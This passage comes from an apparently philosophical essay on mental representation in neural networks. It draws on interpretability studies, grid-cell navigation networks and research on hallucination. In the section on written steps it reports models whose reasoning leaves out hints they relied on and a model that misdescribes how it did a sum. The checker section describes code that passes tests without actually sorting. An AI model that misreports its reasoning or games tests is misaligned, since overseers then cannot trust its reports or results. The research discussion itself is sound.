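In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found a fuller plan in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Using linear probes, the researchers could read from its activations which way it would later move through a square or push a box. They could also make the network follow a different route by writing that route into its activations. The network did better when it had extra computing steps before it moved, although the board did not change during them. This is close to what Artiga calls offline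 use, as when a rat's place cells run through a route in advance.

These games fit Clark and Toribio's argument better than most of the couplets. A language model can attend to the earlier word that sets the rhyme, but nothing on a chessboard marks a move two turns away. The network has to compute that move from the position, and the interventions show that its choice depends on the result. So these networks do use inner stand-ins for absent things, at least in the thin sense.

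Kiverstein and Rietveld could accept this. They hold that computational systems, unlike living things, have no purposes of their own and must therefore rely on internal representations and on goals that come from their programming. On their view, we learn nothing about how people plan by studying a Sokoban network. But nobody programmed this network's plans, so it differs less from a living thing that learns than they suggest.

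### One state for very different inputs

Clark later explained why abstract properties seem to need representations. To treat very different inputs alike, a system must first map them to a common inner state, and the content of that state is the abstract property. Beckmann and Queloz likewise think that a feature gives a model something like a concept when the feature unites varied descriptions of one thing.

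An example from Claude 3.5 Haiku fits Clark's description closely. When it adds 36 and 59, the model uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature becomes active when the model is about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is

1959 + 36 = 1995.

The model uses the same feature when processing a sum and a bibliography, although the two look nothing alike. When researchers replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the year the model predicted in the bibliography changed from 1995 to 1998.

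Degenaar and Myin deny that an inner state produced by different causes has to represent what those causes have in common. A push, a puff of air and a magnet can all move a piece of iron, and the movement represents none of them. This comparison is weak because nothing uses the iron's movement, but Facchin borrows a better one from Ramsey. The firing rate of a car's spark plugs depends on many combinations of pedal positions and cruise-control settings, and the engine's speed depends on the firing rate, but few people would say that the spark plugs represent anything.

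Unlike that of the spark plugs, the effect of the addition features depends on the rest of the problem. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards writing "9", but in (4 + 5) × 3 they supply an intermediate result, and the model writes "27". This makes it natural to describe them as standing for a sum, though Hutto and Myin could still describe this flexibility in causal terms.

Facchin also argues that some abstract tasks need no inner state of this kind. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, although no single property of the echo separates the two. A network with no layer between input and output did this fairly well, and Facchin correctly concludes that the echo itself carried enough information. But the networks with a middle layer did better, so an intermediate state can help even when the task does not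 require one.

### Putting the steps in writing

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write:

47 × 30 = 1410

47 × 6 = 282

1410 + 282 = 1692

Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the network doesn't have to do the whole multiplication in one pass. This looks like Facchin's example of expert sudoku players, who write possible numbers in the cells instead of remembering them. It also fits Degenaar and Myin's suggestion that the sophisticated reasoning of language users might involve only public symbols and the skill of handling them.

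Researchers can test whether the written steps work like a sudoku player's marks. Suppose someone changes 282 to 292 before the model writes the last line. If the model now answers 1702, it relied on what was written. If it still answers 1692, it got the result in some other way. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind, cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. On some tasks the model's answer often changed, and on others it hardly depended on the reasoning. The models they used are now several generations old, so current models may rely on their written reasoning to a different degree.

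Written steps can also leave out what drove an answer. In 2025 another Anthropic team slipped hints about the right answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Explanations given after an answer can be inaccurate too. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, instead of the mixture of rough methods it had used. It wrote this explanation too late to affect the answer, so the explanation was not an external aid to thinking.

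Extra text can help even when it carries no information. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering, which let them solve two artificial problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots gave the transformers more positions at which to compute, and attention let the final answer draw on the results. In a case like this, the useful intermediate steps are in the activations and cannot be read from the output.

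Written reasoning therefore supports the enactivist picture only where the answer depends on the text. Even then, only part of the work happens outside the network. To get from 1410 and 282 to 1692, the network still has to register both numbers and add them, and it may do this with features like those for 6 and 9. Facchin recognises that the visitor to Milan likewise has to make sense of the signs she follows, but he treats how she does so as a separate question.

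Written steps are easier for Hutto and Myin to explain because they belong to a public language. The line "47 × 6 = 292" is false given how people use those symbols, so Hutto and Myin can place the mistake in the text without attributing content to any activation. They cannot do this for the Sokoban network, which writes nothing down. If its inner plan sent a box through a wall, they would have to say that the plan leads to failure but is not mistaken about the wall.

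## Maps and grid cells in navigation networks

Rats can take short cuts to food and find their way in complete darkness. Neuroscientists usually explain these abilities by a map in the rat's brain, which is the standard biological example of structural representation. Researchers have also trained neural networks to navigate, and they can test more directly whether a network uses a map than whether a rat does.

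### Cells that track position

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus becomes active when the rat is in a particular region of its surroundings, so an experimenter who knows each cell's region can tell from the cells' activity where the rat is. Each grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, becomes active at many points, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. According to Jeffery (2021), in *How environmental movement constraints shape the neural code for space*, these points are about 30 centimetres apart for some cells and can be metres apart for others.

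Grid cells come in groups called modules, in which all the cells have the same lattice but each is shifted by a different amount. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement suits path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements.

A corridor with 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14, shows the idea in one dimension. A rat with one place cell for each position would need 15 cells. With two modules it would need only eight: three cells whose activity repeats every three positions, and five whose activity repeats every five. At position 7, cell 1 of the small module and cell 2 of the large one are active (counting from 0), because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 2 when divided by 5. If the rat walks four steps forward, the activity in each module moves on by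 four cells, wrapping round at the end:

(1 + 4) mod 3 = 2

(2 + 4) mod 5 = 1

These are the remainders for position 11, where the rat is now. The same rule works at every position, so the brain would not have to learn a separate one for each.

### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

In 2007 the neuroscientists Johnson and Redish recorded place cells in rats running through two mazes, one with a single T-shaped junction and one with four. At the last junction the rat had to turn left or right. Only one side led to food, and a sound before the turn indicated which. A rat that chose wrongly had to run about three metres before it could try again. Trained rats often paused at this junction, and during the pause cells for places along one side became active, then cells for places along the other. These "sweeps" did not depend on which way the rat was facing.

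Pfeiffer and Foster published a similar result in 2013. On an open floor two metres square with 36 marked locations, their rats alternated between searching for food at random locations and returning to a home location that changed every day. When a rat paused before a journey, its place cells fired in a sequence that matched the path it was about to take.

Several philosophers take these sweeps as evidence that rats consult a map to plan a route. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto disagree. They hold in general that likeness does not amount to content, and they also argue that something can be like a map without being used as one, since almost anything is like a map in some respect. For the rat to use a sweep as a map, some other part of its brain would have to use the sweep as a stand-in for a route and compare it with the alternatives. Johnson and Redish had already written that sweeps are not enough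 for considering future possibilities unless some mechanism evaluates them. When Segundo-Ortin and Hutto were writing, it was unclear whether, how or where this happened.

They suggest, following the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, that the firing may be an early part of the action itself rather than a separate process that informs a decision. This fits Pfeiffer and Foster's results well, because the rats took the paths that the sequences matched. It fits the maze results less well, because one of the two sweeps covered a side that the rat did not choose. An enactivist could say that the rat was getting ready to go either way, but would then also need a process that settles which way it goes.

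### What later neuroscience adds

Dorrell and Whittington describe progress in understanding how the brain updates its position code. Some cells respond both to points on a lattice and to the animal's heading. In the leading model, these cells activate grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in that direction, much as the activity in the corridor example moves along when the rat walks. Estimates of the real connections between the cells match this pattern. Models of this kind can also produce sweeps, which helps explain how sweeps arise but not how a rat might use them to choose a route.

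Neuroscientists have also tested whether animals need grid cells. In the most precise experiment that Dorrell and Whittington cite, removing one type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells disrupted those cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the animals got worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call such evidence "specific and strong". But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, cite the same experiment as an example of how hard it is to separate the effects of grid cells from those of the surrounding tissue. Their caution is reasonable, because removing a receptor may also change how the circuit learns.

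This evidence makes it likely that the brain uses the grid code to keep track of position, which goes beyond the code merely resembling a map. It doesn't settle whether the brain also uses the code to plan. A direct test would be to replace one sweep with another while the rat pauses and see whether the rat's choice changes to match.

Jeffery's review reports that the lattice is often distorted, which suggests a different test of whether animals use it. In a maze of parallel corridors connected at their ends, the pattern repeated in every corridor, as if the rat had not moved sideways. On a vertical wall that rats climbed by standing on pegs, the lattice turned into stripes. Jeffery concludes that the map adapts to the movements an environment allows, which enactivists would welcome, but leaves open whether the distortions affect behaviour. If rats confused the corridors in the way we would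 expect from the repeated pattern, that would be good evidence that the pattern guides them.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

If a lattice is a good way to track position, a neural network that learns to track position might develop one. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to do this. At each step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's two coordinates. Training also penalised large weights and high activity. Some units came to respond at regularly spaced points, although in a square arena the lattice was rectangular, unlike a rat's. Others responded along walls. The wall units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, as the corresponding cells do in young rats.

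In the same year, Banino, Barry and colleagues reported triangular lattices in a network's activity in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. They trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells as a simulated rat explored a square 2.2 metres wide. The layer before the output had 512 units, and the researchers switched off a random half of them at each step, a common technique called dropout. After 15 seconds of movement, the network's estimate of the rat's position was wrong by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained network. By the researchers' measure, 129 of the 512 units, or 25%, resembled grid cells. No such units appeared when they trained the network without dropout or a similar constraint.

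They then built this network into an agent that learned to find a hidden goal. A second network, the controller, directed the agent's movements. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the controller received a copy of the layer's activity at that spot. It could then compare this goal code with the code for the agent's current position. In the corridor example, a controller with the codes for 7 and 11 could calculate that the goal is four steps ahead.

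When the researchers replaced the goal code with the code for another place, the agent went straight to that place and circled, although no goal was there. This is good evidence that the controller used the code to steer towards a location. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal code lowered the agent's average score to 126.1, while silencing other units left it at 152.5. The grid-like units therefore contributed more than the other units, but the agent could still find the goal without them.

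### How much the designers put in

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the idea that learning path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks of many different designs on the task. Most learned to locate the animal to within ten centimetres, but few had even one unit that passed a standard test for grid cells.

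The outcome depended on what the networks had to output. Grid-like units did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or a set of simulated place cells whose activity simply faded with distance from a centre. They appeared reliably only with a special kind of target, in which each place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its centre. Its activity at distance d from the centre was roughly

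a·exp(−d²/2σ²) − b·exp(−d²/2τ²),

where the first term is the central bump and the second is the wider inhibition. Only a narrow range of values for a, b, σ and τ worked. Real place cells have no such ring. The width of the bump, which the researchers chose, also determined the spacing of the lattice. When they gave the simulated place cells a more realistic variety of sizes, the grid-like units vanished, although the networks tracked position just as well.

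Sorscher and colleagues defend the link between path integration and grid cells but agree that the ring of inhibition is essential. They show mathematically why a target with this ring favours a triangular lattice when units cannot have negative activity. They also criticise Banino and colleagues' network, whose units scored no higher for grid structure than smoothed random noise. The figure of 25% therefore depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

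The group also replied directly to the 2022 criticism. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, the group read the criticism as a complaint about fine-tuning. The group argued that grid-like units survive changes in the width of the target, and that targets without a ring can also produce lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answer that the group tested only widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas they had tested 8 to 20. They add that the lattices from targets without a ring were square and disappeared after changes to training that did not harm path integration. Their best argument is that a network with no information about movement can also develop a lattice if it has the right target. Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments include such a network, so path integration cannot have produced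 its lattice.

Dorrell and Whittington think both sides are partly right. They think the unrealistic place cells are a serious problem, but that sensitivity to settings is not fatal, since the brain might have the right settings. They also find that the target alone does not explain why the cells in a real module all share one orientation. Networks trained without path integration produce lattices tilted at two different angles, and adding path integration to the training aligns them.

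For the debate about representation, the more important result is that nearly all of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks tracked position, whether or not they developed a lattice. A network can have a spatial code without resembling a rat's brain. But these networks had to output position in some form, so it is unsurprising that position can be read from them. Finding a map in a network that learned only to reach its goal would be more telling.

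### Agents that cannot see

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained recurrent networks to move through computer models of real houses. Each agent received its exact position and heading and the coordinates of a goal, for example five metres north and two metres west of its starting point. It had no vision, touch or other means of sensing walls. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by ten degrees or stop. Training rewarded it only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it. The main information it lacked was the layout of the house.

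In houses new to them, the blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts, about as often as agents with a depth camera, but their routes were less direct. Wijmans and colleagues scored each successful attempt by dividing the shortest possible distance by the distance travelled, and scored failures as zero. The blind agents averaged 62.9% and the sighted ones 83.0%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even with information about the better way round each wall.

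The blind agents also spent most of their time following walls. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe decoded from their memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision. An enactivist might compare them to Brooks's robots, which had no stored map.

The importance of memory counts against this comparison. When the researchers limited an agent's memory to the current step, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance improved as they extended the limit, up to about 1,000 steps, in which it travelled 89 metres on average. Part of this failure may come from depriving the network of memory it had been trained to use. But agents trained with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than those with no limit.

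To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent scored 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Not all of this improvement came from the copied memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72%. A memory that an untrained network had built up along the same path was no better than an empty one.

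The second agents left out the first agents' detours and crossed parts of the house that the first agents had not visited. The memory was just as useful for the return journey, which would be surprising if it held only a list of turns. Some second agents received only the memory and their own last action as input, and they often completed journeys of up to five metres.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. They measured its accuracy by the overlap between the predicted open floor A and the true open floor B:

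overlap = area of (A and B) / area of (A or B).

The average overlap was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. This is weaker evidence than the transplants, because the decoder had learned what houses are usually like. If an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder might add a parallel wall to make a corridor.

The results for sighted agents were mixed. Floor plans from a trained agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained agent's by the same measure (40.1% versus 42.9%), but better by another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that networks build maps only when they have no easier solution. That would fit Brooks's view that a robot that can sense its surroundings needs a model of them less.

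### Testing whether a map is used

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's objection to place cells is easier to test in a network than in a rat. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded about 250 place cells, a tiny part of a rat's brain, and researchers cannot return a rat to exactly an earlier state. They can record every unit of a network, erase or replace its memory, and rerun it from the same state with one change. DeepMind (2018) called the agent that Banino and colleagues built an "experimental guinea pig" for theories of grid cells.

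Even so, the experiments on blind agents do not fully answer the objection. Limiting an agent's memory shows that the agent needs memory, but not which information it needs from it. The transplants show that the memory contains usable information about the layout, but the second agents learned to use that information in their own training, and the first agents may have used it differently. Wijmans and colleagues do not claim to know how the network stores or builds its map.

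The substituted goal in Banino and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the agent used the code, because the agent went to the place that the false code matched. But the designers had set up the controller to receive both codes, although it had to learn what to do with them.

A stronger test would be to edit a blind agent's memory, as researchers edited the board state encoded in Othello-GPT. Suppose they could make the part of the memory that encodes an open doorway encode a wall instead. An agent that uses its memory as a map should then take another door, whichever side it approaches from and whatever goal lies beyond. If the memory holds only tendencies to turn at certain points, the edit should change only some of these routes.

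If the agent passed this test, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could no longer say that its memory was merely map-like. They accept that if a system really uses a structure as a map, there is a strong case that the structure plays a representational role. They could still deny that the memory has content, as they could for Othello-GPT's edited board. Experiments could therefore refute their objection about use, but not their objection from the hard problem of content.

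Success in a network would show neuroscientists what kind of change in behaviour to look for when they alter a rat's place cells. It would not establish that rats plan with maps, because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a brain and a network may solve the same task in different ways.

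## Error, hallucination and misrepresentation

Philosophers usually test whether a state has content by asking whether it could be wrong. A forecast that tomorrow will be either wet or dry cannot be wrong, so it gives no information about the weather. If researchers edited a blind agent's memory so that a doorway became a wall, the agent would probably take a longer route, and a representationalist would say that its memory was now wrong about the house.

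The test requires only that the system of states as a whole leave room for error, so some individual states may never be false. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is always true, but people can use the same symbols to write "2 + 2 = 5", which is false.

In teleosemantic theories, a state's history determines what counts as an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Evolution selected these cells for detecting edges, so they misrepresent if they fire when there is no edge. For Hutto and Myin, such a cell has malfunctioned, as a heart can, but has not misrepresented anything.

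Language models offer plenty of errors to study, because they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations.

### Four kinds of failure

"Error" can refer to several different failures, and a system can have one without the others:

- False output: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn.
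- Failure at the training task: A quiz-show transcript reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and a model that is learning to predict text puts nearly all the probability on "Canberra". The model incurs a high loss, although its prediction would have made the sentence true.
- Mismatch between an internal state and its target: After researchers edit Othello-GPT, a probe reads D5 as white, although the moves so far have made it black.
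- Misrepresentation: A traveller believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Her belief is false even if she never acts on it and nobody ever studies her brain.

Hutto and Myin can accept that networks produce false outputs, fail at their training tasks and have internal states that do not match what those states usually track. They deny only that a network's internal states could be false in the way the traveller's belief is.

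A false output does not show that any state inside the model failed to match the facts. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct encodes whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will decline to answer. The model could therefore invent an answer while one of its states correctly encodes that there is none. Attempts to detect lies from a model's internal states also rely on those states differing from the output.

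### The keys and the lock

Jonny Lee argues that error correction justifies talk of content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply with the example of a machine that tries one key after another until the lock turns. The machine deals with failure without representing it. They also point out that Lee concedes that no adequate theory yet explains how a state comes to carry information that could be false. He relies instead on how useful it is to describe states as carrying such information.

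The training algorithm repeatedly changes a neural network's weights to make its predictions fit the text better. Nothing in this procedure has to be true or false of the text, so the fact that a network learned from its errors is no evidence that it represents anything.

The machine would need something more before it could misrepresent a lock. Suppose an engineer adds a camera. The machine now photographs the lock, stores a number from 1 to 5 for its type, and uses that number both to choose a key and to set how far to turn it. If a dirty lens makes it store 5 for a type 3 lock, it picks the wrong key and turns it the wrong distance. Both actions would have suited a type 5 lock, so a single fault explains both errors. The machine can also fail when the number is right, for instance if the lock is rusty.

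So far the engineer has decided what the numbers stand for. For a number to be wrong regardless of what she thinks, the standard has to come from somewhere else, such as the machine's own history. The machine might have learned by trial and error to produce these numbers because they helped it open locks. Wu requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and such a history may not be enough for that. The machine might meet this requirement if it took a new photograph whenever a key stuck and replaced the number, instead of just trying another key.

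Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could reply that the number either suits its task or does not, as a key either fits a lock or does not. They would have to add that the number can suit its task even when the task fails, which brings their description close to a representationalist's.

### Features for familiar names

Some hallucinations seem to begin with an internal state that is active when it should not be. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated the two groups, and scored each feature by

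s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

One feature responded to known names of all four kinds, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another responded instead to unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether the model used these features, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model almost always declined to answer. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

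In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for known names and answers suppress them. The model declined to say which sport a Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

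The researchers also found a hallucination that they had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because his name appeared often in the training data. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by the less well-known Josh Batson, whose name did not activate the features.

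These findings cover only part of the mechanism. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their usual levels, and strengthening the unknown-name features did not stop Haiku from naming Michael Jordan's sport. Both models are also several generations old.

A representationalist can say that Haiku's known-answer features misrepresented the model as able to answer the question about Karpathy. But if the content of those features is "this name is familiar", they were accurate, and the fault lies in the later layers, which produced an answer because the name was familiar. The mushroom network raised the same problem, since its state could mean "poisonous" or "red". An enactivist can avoid choosing between these contents by describing the features as a switch that usually suppresses refusals when the model has an answer, but here suppressed one when it had none.

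### The capital of the wrong state

Other experiments on Haiku give better evidence for misrepresentation, because the wrong answers follow a clear pattern. The Anthropic team had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active in the intermediate steps. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed.

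The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which was wrong for Dallas but right for a city in California. Similarly, the machine with the dirty lens turned the key the right distance for a different lock.

The same pattern appeared in a medical example. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain below her ribs, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, although the question did not mention it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had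 been active from the start.

In each example, a researcher can predict the wrong answer by asking which answer would be right if the altered state were accurate. This is a good reason to treat the altered state as standing in for a place or an illness. An enactivist can make the same prediction by asking which inputs usually produce that state. But to call the California state false of Dallas, and not just unusual after the word "Dallas", a representationalist also needs a standard that the state violates. The obvious place to look for one is the model's training.

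### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why training leads to hallucinations even if every statement in the training text is true. Their result concerns base models, which have had only next-token training. They compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, where half the test items are real and half are random errors. For a well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text, they show that roughly

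rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that is missing from its training text. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. If 200 out of 1,000 birthdays in the training text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. They therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts one-off facts like these with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not make errors unavoidable.

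A base model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would no longer be calibrated. Developers can teach a model to give this answer more often in post-training, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

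OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

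p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would score −1 on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

### Which standard a falsehood breaks

If training sets the standard, many hallucinations are not errors. Suppose a text is about to give the birthday of someone the model has never encountered. The model minimises its expected loss by giving all 365 dates the same probability:

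−log(1/365) ≈ 5.9.

A language model that doesn't know a person's birthday can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 365 dates, which gives an expected loss of about 5.9 nats. If it put 90% of the probability on one arbitrary date and spread the rest evenly, its expected loss would be about 8.2. But when the model with the even spread writes a date, that date will be false 364 times out of 365. Next-token training scores the probabilities, not the sentence the model goes on to write, so the false sentence breaks a rule of English speakers but not one that training imposed.

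*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models learn to predict tokens throughout training, any beliefs they have would be about statistical links between tokens. On this view, a model that writes a fluent falsehood may have only true beliefs. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate writing that its makers have constructed, and mostly generates fictional examples of it. Text that gives an invented birthday could therefore be a good example of that class.

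*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply texts and ratings, and that these people can distort those truths. It correctly concludes that hallucination is consistent with an anti-representationalist view of these models. But hallucination is equally consistent with representationalism, which allows for false representations. People can also distort what a child learns, and the child still has beliefs about the world.

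*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and considers what a model's training selected for. It argues that after next-token training, activation vectors and features represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's judgements of the model's answers. It adds that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, such as understanding, without being directed at the world.

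Suppose most of the people who rate a model's answers believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and reward the model for saying so. On this account, if the model's states represent what people believe, they are correct when they lead it to repeat this myth and would be in error if they led it to give the true answer.

But raters sometimes check the facts before they judge an answer. If they look up the Great Wall, they will reward the truth, so what they reward depends on the world as well as on their opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, think that fine-tuning can give a model a function that involves the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes how this might work when developers train a model to produce outputs that people have labelled as true. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that training language models provides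 the kind of selection that teleosemantics requires.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that a model only derives its connection to the world from the raters. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry regardless of anyone's judgment, but a false answer has no consequence for a model unless someone rates it poorly. Cojocariu holds that basic minds connect with their surroundings without content, so he would not attribute content to the frog either.

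Frogs and models do differ, but the difference does not show that a model's states are about the raters. Most people know of Napoleon only through texts and teachers, and schools rewarded them for agreeing with these sources, yet their beliefs are about Napoleon. An enactivist can answer that these people already shared a language and a world with their teachers. The comparison therefore shows only that an indirect link need not rule out content.

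Fine-tuning also creates a puzzle about what the features for familiar names represent. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, but strengthening them changed how often the chat model declined to answer, a behaviour it had learned in fine-tuning. If training determines content, the same feature might have meant "this name is common in texts" before fine-tuning and "I can answer this" afterwards, even though the same names activated it throughout. Philosophers who find this implausible may prefer a theory of content that does not rely on training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for one.

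### Answers that a program can check

Developers also train models on tasks where a program checks the result, so the reward depends much less on human beliefs. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts numbers. The checker runs the function on 3, 1, 2 and gives a reward only if it returns 1, 2, 3. Elegant code that would impress a human rater gets no reward if it returns the wrong order. For mathematics, the checker can compare the model's answer with a known result or verify each step of a proof.

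This is a good reply to the claim that fine-tuning always directs a model's states towards human beliefs. People still write the tests, but they cannot make a faulty function pass by believing that it works. But the reply covers only what a program can check, so it provides a standard for sorting numbers but not for most claims about history or other people.

Even where the reply applies, the reward may not select for exactly the right thing. A function that returned 1, 2, 3 whenever it received three numbers would pass the test above without sorting anything. It would succeed by the standard of training, so a representationalist who relies on training has to say whether the model's function was to write correct programs or to pass tests. Fewer incorrect programs would pass if the tests were more varied, but some might always pass.

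Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could also compare the checker to the lock. The checker accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, and training continues until more answers pass, but no state of the model has to be true or false. To answer them, a representationalist would have to find a state that can be right or wrong whether or not the final answer passes. In a long multiplication, for instance, a model might encode an intermediate result as 292 instead of 282 and still reach the correct answer because a second slip cancels the first. The checker would reward that answer, but the representationalist could still call 292 an error if the same state supplies intermediate results in many other problems and the model usually fails those problems when the state is off by ten.

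## Prediction as the source of content

When a program checks a model's sums, the standard of correctness comes from outside the model. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think prediction can provide a standard from within. A system that predicts its next input soon receives that input, which either matches the prediction or does not, so nobody has to mark the answer. If this view is right, a network might acquire states with accuracy conditions just by learning to predict text.

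Predictive processing is a theory of the brain that comes in several versions. Wiese and Metzinger list its features in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* but warn that not every version has all of them.

### A lizard in the sun

Engineers at Bell Labs developed the basic technique in the 1950s to save bandwidth, as Clark explains in *Surfing Uncertainty*. In most images each pixel resembles its neighbours, so a sender can transmit only the places where a pixel differs from what its neighbours predict. Predictive processing applies this idea to a brain with many layers:

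1. A higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below it.
2. The system compares the prediction with the actual activity.
3. Only the difference, the prediction error, travels upwards.
4. The higher layer adjusts its activity to reduce the error. Over a longer time the connections change too, so that similar input causes less error.

Suppose a lizard's brain has a state v that serves as an estimate of how strongly the sun is shining on it, and its skin sensors read twice the sun's strength. The lizard expects a strength of 3 and so predicts a reading of 6, but the reading is 8. At each step, v changes by

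Δv = 0.1 × [2(8 − 2v) − (v − 3)].

The first term moves v towards a value that would explain the reading, and the second pulls it back towards the value the lizard expected. The estimate rises from 3 through 3.4, 3.6 and 3.7 and settles at 3.8, where the two terms balance. A brain with unreliable sensors should give the first term less weight. If that term had a quarter of the weight, the estimate would settle at 3.5.

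The lizard can also remove the error by moving. If it walks into the shade until the sun's strength on its skin is 3, the reading falls to 6, as the lizard first predicted. Neuroscientists call this active inference.

### Rival readings of the same equations

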